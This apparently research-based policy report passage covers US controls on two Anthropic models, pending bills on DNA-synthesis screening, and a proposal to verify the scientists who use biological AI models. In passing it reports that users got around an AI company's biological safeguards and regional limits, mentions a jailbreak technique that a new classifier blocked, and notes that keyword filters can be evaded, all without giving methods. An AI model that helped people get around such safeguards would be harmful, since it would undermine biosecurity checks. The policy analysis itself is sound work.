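Anthropic turned off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all users because the directive took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time." Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that blocking only foreigners was impractical on a cloud service that many customers share. When a government restricts access by identity before a company can check it, everyone can lose access. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they needed internal controls to evaluate users' nationality.

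The government eased the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5, without a license, to organizations named in an annex to a new letter, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The annex was in effect a government list of approved customers, though for a model meant for cyber defense. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

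Anthropic regained permission by training a new classifier and making commitments to the government, not by learning to verify nationality. Anthropic said the classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It promised to give the government early access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks, and contribute staff and computing to joint research. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reported that Commerce kept the right to restore the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

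The directive was an improvised measure for one company. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

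### The White House Accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Neither step is specific to biology or requires a company to verify its users. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and could still address biology and user verification.

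## What Congress has proposed and whether it reaches users of AI

The November 2026 screening policy covers only buyers with federal funding, and a later president could change it. A law could cover every buyer and would be harder to undo. Two bills on the security of DNA synthesis were pending in December 2026, one in each chamber. Both will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

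### Bills to verify buyers of synthetic DNA

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) on January 29, 2026. Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector.

The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and for companies that make or resell synthesis machines. It would no longer matter whether the buyer had a federal grant. Sellers would have to screen orders against a government list of sequences of concern and "verify the identity and legitimacy of customers." The bill doesn't define either check, so Commerce would decide what counts as proof of a legitimate purpose.

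Suppose the Lisbon biologist's company pays for her viral DNA with its own money, which puts the order outside the November 2026 policy. If her supplier also sells to Americans, the bill would cover that supplier, and the bill's wording doesn't limit the customer check to American customers. The bill wouldn't affect her order if she used a European supplier with no US customers, but such a supplier would be giving up a large market. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers make 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and that US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide.

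S. 3741 is more lenient in one respect than the HHS guidance, which asked suppliers to check the customer's identity on every order. The bill would require Commerce to exempt clearly harmless sequences and products from customer screening. Suppliers could also offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a record of legitimacy. This would save a lot of work on routine orders, but someone inside a trusted university who intended harm would also get the faster review.

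Suppliers would be able to send information about suspicious orders to a shared system, run by Commerce or an independent organization, to catch split orders. The system would resemble the third-party database that Hopkins proposed in response to the AI Action Plan. Commerce would audit suppliers and test them at random intervals by acting as an adversary would. The attorney general could sue individual violators for up to $500,000 and organizations for up to $750,000. The November 2026 policy, by contrast, penalizes the institution that buys the DNA.

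The bill never mentions artificial intelligence. Its closest references are a warning that the growing ability to design novel sequences may increase the risk of new pathogens, and an instruction for NIST to research models that predict what a sequence does.

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 could still lead indirectly to a policy on AI users, because it would give OSTP 90 days to assess federal oversight of biosecurity and identify gaps in the government's authority. In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, a Federation of American Scientists commentary, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) welcomed this review and called the deadline ambitious but necessary. OSTP could conclude that someone should check the users of biological AI models, but the bill doesn't require it to consider the question.

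The House bill, H.R. 10197, is newer. It was introduced on August 31, 2026, and referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, the bill is meant to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce."

NTI thinks each bill has strengths and wants the sponsors to merge them. The merged bill would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers, whether its customers were American or foreign. This would close a gap in S. 3741, which would not apply to a US company that sold only abroad. NTI also wants NIST to test screening tools against sequences designed with AI. NTI hopes to see the merged bill enacted early in the next Congress, so the sponsors would have to introduce a new bill.

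A more modest bill has advanced further. Representatives Andrea Salinas, a Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Republican, introduced the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (H.R. 3029) in April 2025. The House passed it in July 2026, and BillTrack50, another tracking service, shows it reaching the Senate on July 21. According to a House Science Committee summary, the bill would authorize NIST to do research and convene a public-private consortium on standards for DNA screening. The standards would be voluntary, so the bill would not require any supplier to verify a customer. It could still make a later mandate more useful. Mehta and Hopkins warn that without reliable ways to measure whether screening works, mandates could become compliance exercises with little security value.

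Several earlier bills lapsed without becoming law:

- The Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act (S. 2356), from Senators John Hickenlooper and Ted Budd, dates from July 18, 2023.
- The Securing Gene Synthesis Act (H.R. 4702 and S. 2400), from Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Ed Markey, followed three days later. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, credits it with first proposing mandatory screening.
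- A broader U.S. Senate (2023) bill of the same month would have told HHS to update its guidance, including its advice on checking customers' identity and legitimacy. HHS published new guidance that October anyway.
- An earlier version of the NIST bill (H.R. 9194), from Representatives Yadira Caraveo and McCormick, dates from August 2024.

### The open letter of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA suppliers, scientists and former security officials in a letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organize the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

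The letter asks suppliers of synthetic DNA and makers of synthesis machines to screen requests for sequences of concern and verify that customers are legitimate before shipping. It also asks them to keep records of orders and sequences, so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past the first check. Some sequences look suspicious only when an investigator sees what else the customer bought.

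The signers wanted Congress to act "this session" and suggested that states consider their own requirements. They said advances in AI made this urgent, noting that AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about difficult laboratory procedures. They also acknowledged that the evidence on current risk is "genuinely mixed" and that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI.

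The letter contains no requests of AI companies, so their leaders were calling for a legal duty that would fall on another industry and burden them little. But the chief executives of two US DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed. Many of the largest suppliers already screen voluntarily, so a mandate would mostly add costs for competitors that don't. The suppliers' support therefore suggests that companies with experience of screening consider it workable, though it doesn't show that screening is cheap.

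### Bills on cloud computing, AI models and data

The bills that deal directly with AI mostly regulate computing power, models or data. In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published an outline that came fairly close to customer verification. It would have required companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power for AI development to know and vet their customers, especially foreign ones. The senators were concerned about biological weapons, among other dangers, but the customers to be vetted were the people training powerful models. In December 2024 they and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616), which lapsed about two weeks later when that Congress ended.

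Representative Mike Lawler's Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) passed the House in January 2026. It would let the Commerce Department apply export controls when foreigners use restricted chips through the cloud. This would give cloud companies a reason to identify their foreign customers, as the cloud rule proposed in 2024 would have. The bill does not target people who only send questions to a finished model.

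Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a Department of Energy testing program before release. Like CAISI's evaluations, these tests would not identify a model's users.

Other bills address biology more specifically. A bill Markey backed in 2023 would have required HHS to assess how people could use AI to develop pathogens and other weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Senators Want Assessment of AI Created Biosecurity Threats*. In June 2026, a bipartisan group introduced the Web of Biological Data Act (H.R. 9307 and S. 4770), which is meant to make it easier for US researchers to get high-quality biological data. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, described the bill in *Congress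 Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026).

None of the bills described here would require an AI company to find out who is using a finished model for biology, or why.

### A proposal to verify scientists who use biological AI models

In *Know Your Scientist* (February 2026), Feldman, Feldman and Anton set out how such a check could work. They argue that if suppliers check who orders DNA, AI companies should also check who uses the tools that design it. Their proposal covers biological AI models that run on a company's or laboratory's servers, but not general-purpose chatbots, which many people have ordinary reasons to use.

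They distrust content filters because they think nobody can yet reliably judge whether a biology request or answer is dangerous. Users can get around keyword filters, and filters that check for similarity to known pathogens miss novel designs. Current methods cannot predict from a sequence alone whether a protein will be toxic or whether a change will make a virus more harmful. They therefore want the host to assess whether it can trust the user as well as whether the output is safe.

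The proposal has three tiers. In the first, a scientist applies for access through a university, company or other research institution. The institution confirms who the scientist is, judges whether the planned use is legitimate and vouches for the scientist. The host decides which institutions to trust, and applies stricter standards for more dangerous models. It also refuses anyone on government lists, such as those of sanctioned people and terrorist organizations. An independent researcher can apply through a sponsoring institution, which risks its own standing if the researcher misuses the model.

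The second tier is output screening, in which the host compares each generated sequence with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If it finds a match that the user's stated purpose doesn't explain, it can freeze the output until a person reviews it. A scientist working on a flu vaccine would be expected to generate sequences that resemble flu proteins, so the reviewer would let the work continue. The same output from someone who had claimed to be studying mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, would lead to a closer investigation.

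Output screening uses the same imperfect tools that the paper criticizes. A reviewer can compare a match with the stated purpose, which makes false alarms easier to resolve. The stated purpose doesn't help with a completely novel toxin, because the software would find no match to review.

The third tier looks for patterns over weeks or months, such as repeated flagged outputs or a gradual move away from the declared project. A person must review the case before the host suspends anyone. Hosts would also share a list of users and institutions that had lost access, so that someone banned from one model couldn't move to another.

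Feldman and colleagues argue that hosts could start checking users immediately through their terms of service, without a new law. Federal agencies could then make research grants conditional on these checks, much as they already do for DNA purchases, and NIST could write standards. For the riskiest models, the government might vet individual scientists, as it already does in its program for dangerous pathogens. In that program, the Justice Department assesses people who want access, and their institutions control it day to day.

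The history of DNA screening suggests this could take a while. Epstein and colleagues report that policy specialists have discussed for about two decades having institutions vouch for DNA buyers, but that it hadn't happened by 2026.

### Arguments over verifying AI users

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got around its biological safeguards and regional limits, which gives some support to verification. These cases show that automated safeguards and location checks can fail even when the user has no apparent wish to cause harm. If Anthropic had verified these scientists, it could perhaps have given those in permitted regions the answers they needed and monitored other users more closely.

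The report is weaker evidence that verification would stop an attack. Working scientists are the people most likely to pass a legitimacy check, and someone in an excluded region could borrow a colleague's account. Feldman and colleagues accept that no access control fully solves the problem of malicious insiders, and that a government could set up a fake research institution. They expect verification to work best against people acting alone. Their proposal also leaves out general-purpose models, such as the one in the Anthropic case.

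The main argument against checking AI users is that checking DNA buyers is more effective, because most designs need synthetic DNA no matter which model produced them. Feldman and colleagues reply that people can gather dangerous knowledge, share designs or order the DNA abroad without going through a US supplier's checks. A DNA order also doesn't reveal whether a chatbot has taught the buyer how to grow a virus.

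Open-weight models, which people can download and run privately, are a more serious obstacle because no host can check the users. Feldman and colleagues concede that their system works only if developers don't release the model openly. They suggest using export controls or conditions on federal funding to keep the most capable biological models on hosts' servers, which they think would slow their spread but not stop it. Such restrictions would conflict with the AI Action Plan, which encourages open models. They would also come too late for Evo 2, which the paper cites as a model that may need strict access controls, because its developers have already published the weights.

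Verification also burdens legitimate researchers. Harvard's Belfer Center warns that overreaching regulation could slow US biomedical innovation, but it considers weak regulation dangerous too. It recommends that licensed auditors enforce biosecurity safeguards at the companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models. This would shift the burden from individual scientists to developers, but it would still depend on safeguards that people can get around.

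Feldman and colleagues expect little inconvenience, because scientists already need institutional approval for grants and laboratory work and most would apply for access only once. That is plausible at a large university. But the Lisbon biologist's small company might have no biosafety committee and no relationship with the host, so she might have to ask a university to sponsor her and explain her commercial project to it.

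The proposal would also have the host log her activity, giving it a record of what she was designing, possibly months before she applied for a patent. It lets each host decide review times and appeals. S. 3741 at least protects customer information from public records requests when it is held in the shared system for DNA orders. AI users would need similar protection, along with limits on how long hosts could keep their designs.

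People without an employer would probably lose the most. The hobbyist in HHS's example could buy DNA without an institution's backing, but under the three-tier system an institution would have to take responsibility for her before she could use the model at all. Feldman and colleagues defend this by arguing that people outside research institutions have little reason to use tools that could design a pandemic pathogen. The argument is reasonable for the most dangerous models but much weaker for small protein models, for which Feldman and colleagues would let hosts set less strict requirements.
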